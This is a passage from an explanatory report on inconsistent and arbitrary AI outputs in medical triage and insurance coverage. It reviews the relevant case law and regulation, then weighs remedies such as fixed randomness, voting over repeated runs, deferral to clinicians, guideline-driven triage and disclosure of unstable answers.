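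The Swindon trust might well have won if it had said it couldn't afford Herceptin for everyone. But the health secretary had told trusts not to refuse the drug on cost alone, and the trust had gone further and treated cost as irrelevant. The court therefore asked what could make one eligible woman exceptional and another not. The trust offered no evidence of any clinical difference. The only example its barrister gave of an exceptional patient was a woman whose child had a life-limiting condition.

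The judges couldn't see how that would justify funding her and refusing another woman. They wrote that "where the clinical needs are equal, and resources are not an issue", a trust can't choose between eligible patients by personal characteristics unrelated to healthcare. They held the policy irrational and quashed the refusal.

This is very close to the moral principle that like cases should be treated alike, and it could apply to AI. If an NHS body had enough of a drug for everyone eligible but let a random draw inside a model decide who got it, the draw would be no better a reason than the sick child. If an identical patient had got the drug, that would be good evidence that the refusal had no clinical basis.

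But the judges said that a trust short of money could lawfully fund a woman with a disabled child and refuse a woman in different circumstances. It also didn't help Rogers that other trusts were already paying for Herceptin, and her barrister accepted that their policies were largely irrelevant. Two women with the same tumour could therefore get different funding decisions in different towns, which the British press calls a postcode lottery.

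Rogers also challenged a policy, which a court can read and test. If a patient objected to a single answer from a model, the NHS body could say that its policy is to treat everyone by clinical need and that the model made a mistake in her case. The judges in *Rogers* repeated an earlier warning that courts don't rule on the merits of medical judgements. The patient would have to show that it was irrational to rely on the model at all, or to keep relying on it after tests had shown how much its answers varied.

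*Rogers* remains a standard authority on NHS funding. In *Murphy, R (on the application of) v Salford Primary Care Trust*, another dispute over a drug, the High Court listed it among the cases whose principles are "not controversial". But the Supreme Court has since held, in *R (Gallaher Group) v Competition and Markets Authority* (2018), that English administrative law has no free-standing right to equal treatment, and that inconsistency counts only as a sign that a decision may be irrational. In that case, a regulator had repaid one company's fine because of an assurance it had mistakenly given. Two other companies that had settled in the same investigation asked for the same treatment and lost.

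### Insurers that end care early

The best-known American lawsuits about algorithms in healthcare concern almost the opposite of random variation. They involve Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover many older Americans in place of the government's own insurance. A program called nH Predict estimates how much more care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing them with similar past patients.

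Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle, got about 19 days of rehabilitation before UnitedHealthcare stopped paying (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*). His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other customers say the insurer applied the program's "rigid criteria" instead of doctors' judgement and threatened to dismiss staff who departed from them. In effect, they accuse it of treating unlike patients alike. UnitedHealth denies using the program this way, and its subsidiary Optum says the program doesn't make coverage decisions (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

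In *The Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed five of the customers' seven claims. Federal Medicare rules govern how insurers like UnitedHealth decide what to cover, and they override state laws on the same subject, so the court couldn't use state law to judge whether relying on nH Predict was reasonable. The two surviving claims rest on the insurer's own documents, in which it said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" made its decisions. The court can settle those claims just by comparing what the company promised with what it did.

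In a similar case against another insurer, *The Estate of Joanne Barrows v. Humana, Inc* (2025), a federal court in Kentucky also dismissed some claims and let others continue. It read most of them as complaints that customers had paid for an individual assessment by medical professionals and not received it. On that reading, a customer could have a claim even if she never fell ill, because she paid too much for her policy, and an insurer could break its promise even if it reached the right decision about every patient.

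One Humana customer, Sharon Merkley, does describe inconsistent decisions. She says she received seven refusals for the same care within 30 days, with a new one each time she won an appeal. Customers must normally finish a long series of official appeals before they can sue, and the Kentucky judge excused the plaintiffs from this partly because, if the allegations are true, no patient could ever reach the end. The court didn't treat the inconsistency as a wrong in itself.

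Potter, a critic of the industry, also explains the claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". The figure comes from the complaint against UnitedHealth, which says that only about 0.2% of patients appealed refusals, and that about 90% of the appealed refusals were reversed. Out of 10,000 refusals, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The other 9,980 refusals may include many mistakes, but the appeals can't show how many, because people with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal.

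No court has yet decided whether UnitedHealth broke its promise. In March 2026 a judge ordered it to hand over documents going back to 2017, including the records of its internal AI review board and everything that analyses or discusses nH Predict, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. In May, the Minnesota court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the customers until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected, and scheduled the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may slip, because on 1 September a judge let the company amend its defence and told both sides to propose new deadlines, according to the court's minutes in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group Inc* (2026).

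### Safety rules for the product

Regulators can act before anyone is harmed. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is unusual in mentioning consistency. It classes emergency triage systems as high-risk, along with AI in most medical devices that need outside certification. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to "perform consistently in those respects" throughout their lifetime. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people interact with them.

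The duty to perform consistently seems to concern a system's overall performance rather than its answer to one patient. A developer could cite a nearly constant average score, like GPT-5.6 Sol's, even if many individual answers change between runs. The duty of resilience is more useful to a regulator, because a patient who types "collapsed lung" instead of "pneumothorax" is a person interacting with the system. But the Act doesn't set a maximum flip rate, and regulators enforce Article 15, which gives patients no right to damages.

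Under the original text, these duties would apply to triage systems from August 2026 and to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively. Under either timetable, Article 15 doesn't yet bind the makers of AI medical devices.

European patients may get more direct help from the new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A person injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A patient could argue that nobody expects a triage program to change its advice when a word is replaced with a synonym, though the maker might answer that no program, doctor or nurse is perfectly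 consistent.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks whether there is reasonable assurance that a medical device is safe and effective. This standard concerns the device's performance across patients, so a model can meet it even if some individual answers vary. Makers normally need a new review for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, but since 2022 the law has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes in advance. A company can then update its software within the plan, and some patients may lawfully get a different answer after an update.

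Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians from the FDA's device rules, provided that it doesn't analyse medical images and that the clinician can review the basis for each recommendation without relying mainly on the software. The exemption rests on the assumption that clinicians will catch the software's mistakes, but they can't tell from the reasons given for a single answer whether that answer is stable.

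### When the instability falls on one group

Discrimination law gives patients clearer rights, but only against differences in treatment linked to a protected characteristic. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools", which range from paper flowcharts to AI. Since May 2025, hospitals and insurers have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure one of these characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's extension to gender identity but left its other protections in place.

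The duty to search might not cover a language model that reads only a patient's message. The message may not state the patient's race or national origin, but its spelling and dialect can reveal both. The general ban on discrimination still applies, but someone would first have to notice a pattern of unequal treatment.

A hospital might still be liable if its model disadvantaged women and men about equally often, as Nemotron-3-Super did when Young and Matthews swapped patients' genders and names. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), an employment case, the Supreme Court said that an employer who mistreats a woman because of her sex can't excuse it by mistreating a man because of his. If courts took the same view of triage, each patient whose level dropped because of their sex would have a complaint. Proving that sex was the cause would be difficult, because changing only a patient's first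 name also changed many levels in the same study.

Instability itself might count as discrimination if one group suffers more of it. Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues make this argument about hiring under Canadian law in *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024). Suppose that equally accurate models disagree about 5% of men and 15% of women. Even if error rates are the same for both groups, women are less able to predict the outcome or plan around it, which the researchers think could be an adverse impact on a protected group. They also note that the law offers few arguments against arbitrariness that affects everyone equally.

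### What a patient can claim

The table sets out how far each standard would help a patient whose only evidence is that a similar patient got a better answer.

| Standard | What a court or regulator asks | Is the other patient's answer enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, England and US | Was the care reasonable? | No |
| US due process | Did the state use a reliable method and a fair procedure? | No |
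| Review of US federal agencies | Did the agency give good reasons? | Sometimes, if it can't explain the difference |
| "Class of one" | Did officials single someone out on purpose, without a rational basis? | No, without proof of intent |
| Irrationality, England | Does the policy have a rational basis? | Sometimes, if needs are equal and money isn't an issue |
| Insurance contract | Did the insurer follow the process it promised? | No |
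| EU AI Act and FDA rules | Does the product perform well enough overall? | No |
| Section 1557 | Did a protected group or characteristic make the difference? | No, without a link to the characteristic |

The comparison with another patient may be enough only under two standards, and both apply to public bodies. A patient of a private hospital has to show careless treatment, a defective product, a broken promise or discrimination, and the different answer another patient received is at most evidence for one of these. A hospital could give its patients a stronger claim by promising in writing that people with the same clinical needs will get the same assessment, but its lawyers would probably advise against this after the rulings against UnitedHealth and Humana.

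## What reduces arbitrary outcomes, and what does it cost?

A hospital that promised the same assessment to patients with the same needs would probably have to combine several remedies, because most reduce only one kind of variation.

| Remedy | What it reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the randomness | Rerun variation | Unstable answers become harder to spot |
| Vote over repeated runs | Rerun variation | More computing, and some wrong answers become more common |
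| Run several models and pass disagreements to a human | Predictive multiplicity | Staff time, and a risk of undertreatment |
| Have the model answer a guideline's questions | Rerun variation, in one test | Poor results when the patient's account is incomplete |
| Rewrite or structure the patient's account | Rewording variation | Lost or invented details |
| Disclose the instability | None directly | People may misread the warning |

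### Fixing the randomness

The simplest remedy is to set the temperature to zero and use software that always adds numbers in the same order. Together these stop answers from varying when the same query is rerun, and they let a hospital reproduce an answer exactly when a patient complains about it. But the answer can still depend on how the query is worded and which model is used, and a nurse who doubts an answer and reruns the query will see the same answer again.

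Greater consistency can mean more consistent errors. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked language models each question ten times and counted a model as consistent on a question if it gave the same answer at least nine times. On a general-knowledge test, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 raised the share of questions that Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered consistently from 50% to 79%. The share it got consistently wrong rose from 7% to 22%, so about half of the added consistency was in wrong answers. Its average accuracy rose only from 61.6% to 64.5%.

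*Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* reports a similar problem with Japanese descriptions of symptoms. Removing almost all the randomness made the answers more reproducible, but the model still under-triaged patients with warning signs.

### Voting over repeated runs

A hospital can instead keep the randomness, run the model several times and use the most common answer. Suppose there are two possible answers and each run independently has a chance p of being right. With five runs,

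chance that the majority is right = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If p is 70% for one patient, the three terms are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. If p is 40% for a second patient, they are 0.230, 0.077 and 0.010, and the majority is right only about 32% of the time. Voting makes the answers steadier in both cases, but it lowers the second patient's chance of getting the right one. With enough runs, the first patient would almost always get the right answer and the second almost never would.

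Majority voting also treats a missed emergency and a false alarm as equally bad. A hospital that worries more about missed emergencies could send the patient to the emergency department if any of the five runs recommends it.

| Patient | One run says "emergency" | Majority of five says it | At least one of five says it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs emergency care, easier case | 70% | 84% | 99.8% |
| Needs emergency care, harder case | 40% | 32% | 92% |
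| Doesn't need emergency care | 10% | 1% | 41% |

The more cautious rule protects the patient with the harder case, but it sends four in ten of the people in the bottom row to hospital unnecessarily.

How much voting improves overall accuracy depends on how a model's errors are spread across patients. A model that gets the same 70% of patients right in every run gains nothing from voting, but one with a 70% chance of being right about each patient reaches 84% accuracy with a vote over five runs. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows that a hospital can learn much about this spread by running a model twice on cases with known answers. If cases with one right and one wrong answer are more than twice as common as cases with two wrong answers, a vote over three runs is sure to be more accurate than a single run, apart from sampling error.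 In one of Liu's experiments, the less accurate of two models overtook the other after voting, so a hospital that plans to use voting shouldn't choose its model by single-run accuracy.

Running a model five times costs about five times as much as running it once, but it needn't take longer if the runs happen at the same time. *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a medical billing system that runs its model several times at once and takes a vote. When two answers tie, the system picks the lower number. On a triage scale where 1 is the most urgent, the same rule would settle every tie in favour of more urgent care, so a hospital should choose its tie-break rule deliberately.

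### Passing disputed cases to a human

Addressing predictive multiplicity requires several models rather than several runs of one model. Lockfisch and colleagues tested groups of two, five and ten copies of an image classifier. A group gives a diagnosis only if all its copies agree. Otherwise it abstains and a human reads the image.

For two copies, we can work out the benefit from the team's averages. On breast ultrasound, an EfficientNetB2 copy misread 11.5% of images, and two copies disagreed on 10.6%. There are only two possible answers, so exactly one copy is wrong whenever they disagree:

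both copies wrong = 11.5% − (10.6% / 2) = 6.2%

Out of 1,000 images, the pair would pass 106 to a human and misread 62 of the other 894. Its accuracy on the images it answered would be about 93%, compared with 88.5% for a single copy. Larger groups abstain more often. If all 50 copies had to agree, a human would read half of these images.

The rule helps much less with chest X-rays, where the copies mostly make the same mistakes. A pair of ConvNeXt copies would still be wrong in about 16% of the readings it answered.

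Some arbitrariness also returns in the choice of which patients a human sees. When one group of ten EfficientNetB2 copies answered an ultrasound image, a second group of ten gave the same answer 87% of the time. In some of the other cases the second group abstained, so whether a radiologist reads a woman's scan can depend on which ten copies the hospital trained.

A less strict rule defers fewer cases. Cooper and colleagues accepted a prediction when at least 87 of their 101 models agreed. On the data about adults' incomes, the error rate was 8% for the people classified and close to 40% for those deferred, compared with 17% for a typical single model. The rule therefore mostly deferred cases where the models were unreliable. But it deferred men more often than women, and on the reoffending data it would have deferred almost half of the people. Averaging groups of models before checking for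 agreement reduced both the deferrals and the gap between men and women in the income data, but the error rate among the people classified rose to 14%.

The deferred cases then go to clinicians, who may be no more consistent than the models, as the repeated melanoma readings showed. If a hospital sends its hardest images to one tired reader, the outcome may still be arbitrary, depending on when that person reads the image instead of on which model the hospital uses.

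Clinicians may also decide differently because the model has abstained. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 US clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure (severe difficulty breathing). The clinicians decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, at first without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to see either all of a model's predictions or the same predictions with the wrong ones (and a few right ones) replaced by the message "the model defers to you".

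| For the conditions with withheld predictions | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed ones than they did without AI. The clinicians had all confirmed beforehand that the message expressed no opinion about the patient. The researchers suggest that some may still have taken it to mean the condition was absent, or that the predictions still on the screen may have drawn their attention to other conditions. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by 2 points among those who had, so training might help. But the researchers didn't design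 the study to compare those groups.

The researchers also used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, which no hospital could do. Language models are not good at deciding when to withhold their own predictions. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) reports that in earlier tests they often answered even when given an explicit option to abstain. A rule based on disagreement between models doesn't rely on a model's own report of uncertainty.

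### Letting a guideline set the urgency

*ALLMTS* describes a telephone triage system that leaves less to the model's judgement. Nurses who answer these calls already follow written guidelines, which list yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient is vomiting blood, in order from the most urgent level of care to the least. The system uses GPT-5.2 to choose one of 314 guidelines and answer its questions from the notes of the call. A fixed rule then recommends the level of care attached to the first "yes" in the list.

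On 566 synthetic cases, the system chose the right one of 14 recommendations 95% of the time, compared with 47% when the researchers asked GPT-5.2 directly. Most of GPT-5.2's errors were over-triage. Some were small, since the 14 options distinguish, for example, between seeing a clinician within 4 hours and within 24. When GPT-5.2 chose among only five broad bands of urgency, it was right 67% of the time.

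Most of the improvement came from the guideline itself. The model reached 90% accuracy when it picked a recommendation with the chosen guideline pasted into its prompt. Answering the questions one at a time and applying the rule added the other five percentage points.

The researchers also ran each method ten times on 50 of the cases and checked whether it got the band of urgency right.

| Method | Right in all ten runs | Wrong in all ten runs | Mixed |
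|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 asked directly | 28 | 12 | 10 |
| GPT-5.2 with the guideline in the prompt | 43 | 1 | 6 |
| Guideline questions and fixed rule | 47 | 0 | 3 |

About 70% of the direct model's wrong answers came from the 12 cases it never got right, and neither voting nor a lower temperature would have corrected those. On the 10 mixed cases, it was right in about half of the runs, so voting would probably have fixed some and made others worse. The guideline corrected most of the systematic errors and also reduced variation between reruns.

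However, the company that owns the guidelines also wrote the cases, each to test one question in one guideline. A system that follows those guidelines should do well on these cases, and some of the direct model's "errors" may be advice that another guideline would support. On two sets of cases from other researchers, the system's accuracy was only 41% and 58%. Clinical experts judged that many of those case descriptions lacked detail the guidelines require, and that a nurse would have had to ask another question.

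The system can't ask for missing information, and it treats anything missing from the notes as a "no". If a patient doesn't mention that their headache came on suddenly, the system will wrongly answer "no" every time to a question about sudden onset. The researchers are developing a version that can ask for missing facts or pass the case to a nurse.

They also didn't test whether rewording the notes changes the answers. Wording can still affect a model's answers when it has the right documents. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) asked about treatments in positive and negative terms, giving the model the same trial evidence each time. Alkaeed and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that the answers could still contradict each other.

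A faulty guideline would also fail every patient in the same way. But the system records which question settled each case, so staff could trace the error and correct it for everyone.

### Standardising the patient's account

If wording is the problem, a hospital could put every patient's account into a standard format before the model assesses it. Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, tested this on 1,000 medical exam cases. They had a language model retell each case in a clinical voice and in two patients' voices, one shaped by worries about money and work and the other by family and tradition. Three physicians checked 100 of the cases and found no missing or altered facts.

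Telling a case in the patient's voice could change the diagnosis. The clinical version of one case read "no hallucinations", while the patient's version read "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Eight of 11 models correctly diagnosed Pick's disease from the clinical version, but eight of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, a disease known for visual hallucinations, from the patient's version.

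The researchers compared several ways to narrow the gap.

| What the model did first | Accuracy, clinical voice | Accuracy, patients' voices | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 points |
| Read an instruction to ignore the patient's voice | 63.2% | 54.7% | 8.5 points |
| Rewrote the account as a clinical case | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 points |
| Filled in a fixed form | 56.4% | 51.5% | 4.9 points |

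Rewriting halved the gap mainly by improving the answers to patients. The fixed form narrowed it just as much, but only by lowering accuracy for every voice. The form had no field for exposures or home remedies, which may explain part of the drop.

The rewrites sometimes included plausible details that the patient had never mentioned. After rewriting, the models also gave wrong answers to about a fifth of the patient-voice accounts they had previously answered correctly. These were small open models, with 3 to 24 billion parameters. The patients' versions were also more than twice as long as the clinical ones and often contained extra medical details, so the two weren't strictly equivalent. The gap was about as large where the retellings added little, which suggests that the extra details weren't the main cause.

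Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Green Shielding*, found a different drawback when they used a language model to rewrite 2,697 real patients' questions from an online medical service as neutral case descriptions. Five commercial models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, suggested possible diagnoses. After the rewriting, their lists were shorter and contained fewer implausible conditions, but left out more of the most likely diagnoses and more of the dangerous ones that a doctor would want to rule out. Their answers also expressed uncertainty less often. For triage, a longer list that includes the dangerous condition may be better, even if some of its suggestions are implausible.

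Asking the patient questions can add facts that rewriting can't. *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage* compared the models' advice when they were given only back-pain patients' main complaint with their advice when they were also given answers to a structured questionnaire. The questionnaire generally improved diagnosis, but only ChatGPT 5.1 showed a statistically significant improvement in triage.

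More accurate advice isn't necessarily less sensitive to wording. The questions can also vary if the model chooses them. In *ELICITED*, questions about the details of symptoms made up about 12% to 22% of all questions, depending on the model. A fixed questionnaire asks every patient the same things, but it takes longer and can miss whatever its authors didn't think to include.

### Telling people that an answer is unstable

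Developers could also publish how often their systems' answers change. This flip rate would help a hospital compare products, as long as the developer stated what had changed (the run, the wording or the model) and whether the rate counted cases or trials. It would be less useful to a nurse, because knowing that rewording changes one answer in ten doesn't tell her which of her patients are affected.

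She would learn more from a notice about the individual case. The simplest version would use the model's own probabilities, which can work well for flagging results that might change if the model were run again. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes an automated grader that marked the same chemistry answers five times. About 3% of its verdicts changed at least once, and in every such case the average probability was between 40% and 60%. A "borderline" notice for cases in that range would have flagged every verdict that changed.

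The same notice would miss much of the variation caused by rewording. Alkaeed's team found that changes in a model's confidence were only weakly related to how often rewording changed its answers, and that many models were overconfident. To warn that an answer may depend on wording, a hospital would have to run several wordings of each case and pay for the extra runs.

A hospital can also run a model repeatedly and notify the clinician of how consistent its answers are. Pinhanez's team labelled a model "sure" of a question if at least nine of its ten answers matched. At temperature 1.0, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right on 86% of the questions it was "sure" of, well above its average accuracy of 61.6%. But the larger Llama 3.3 70B, at temperature 0.3, was "sure" of 98% of questions and right on 81% of those, almost the same as its overall accuracy, so a clinician would learn very little from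 the label. The hospital could make the check more informative by running it at a higher temperature than it uses for the answer.

A notice helps only if it leads to a better decision, and the deferral message in Jabbour's study often didn't. A notice that gave the reason and a next step might work better, for example: "The urgency changed when we reworded this case. Please ask when the pain began." Hospitals would need to test such a message before relying on it.

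Patients at home need a next step even more, because they may have nobody to ask. Someone who hopes to avoid the hospital could take "borderline" as a reason to stay home. If the notice included a nurse's phone number, the patient wouldn't have to decide alone what to do, but the service would have to pay for enough nurses to answer the calls.
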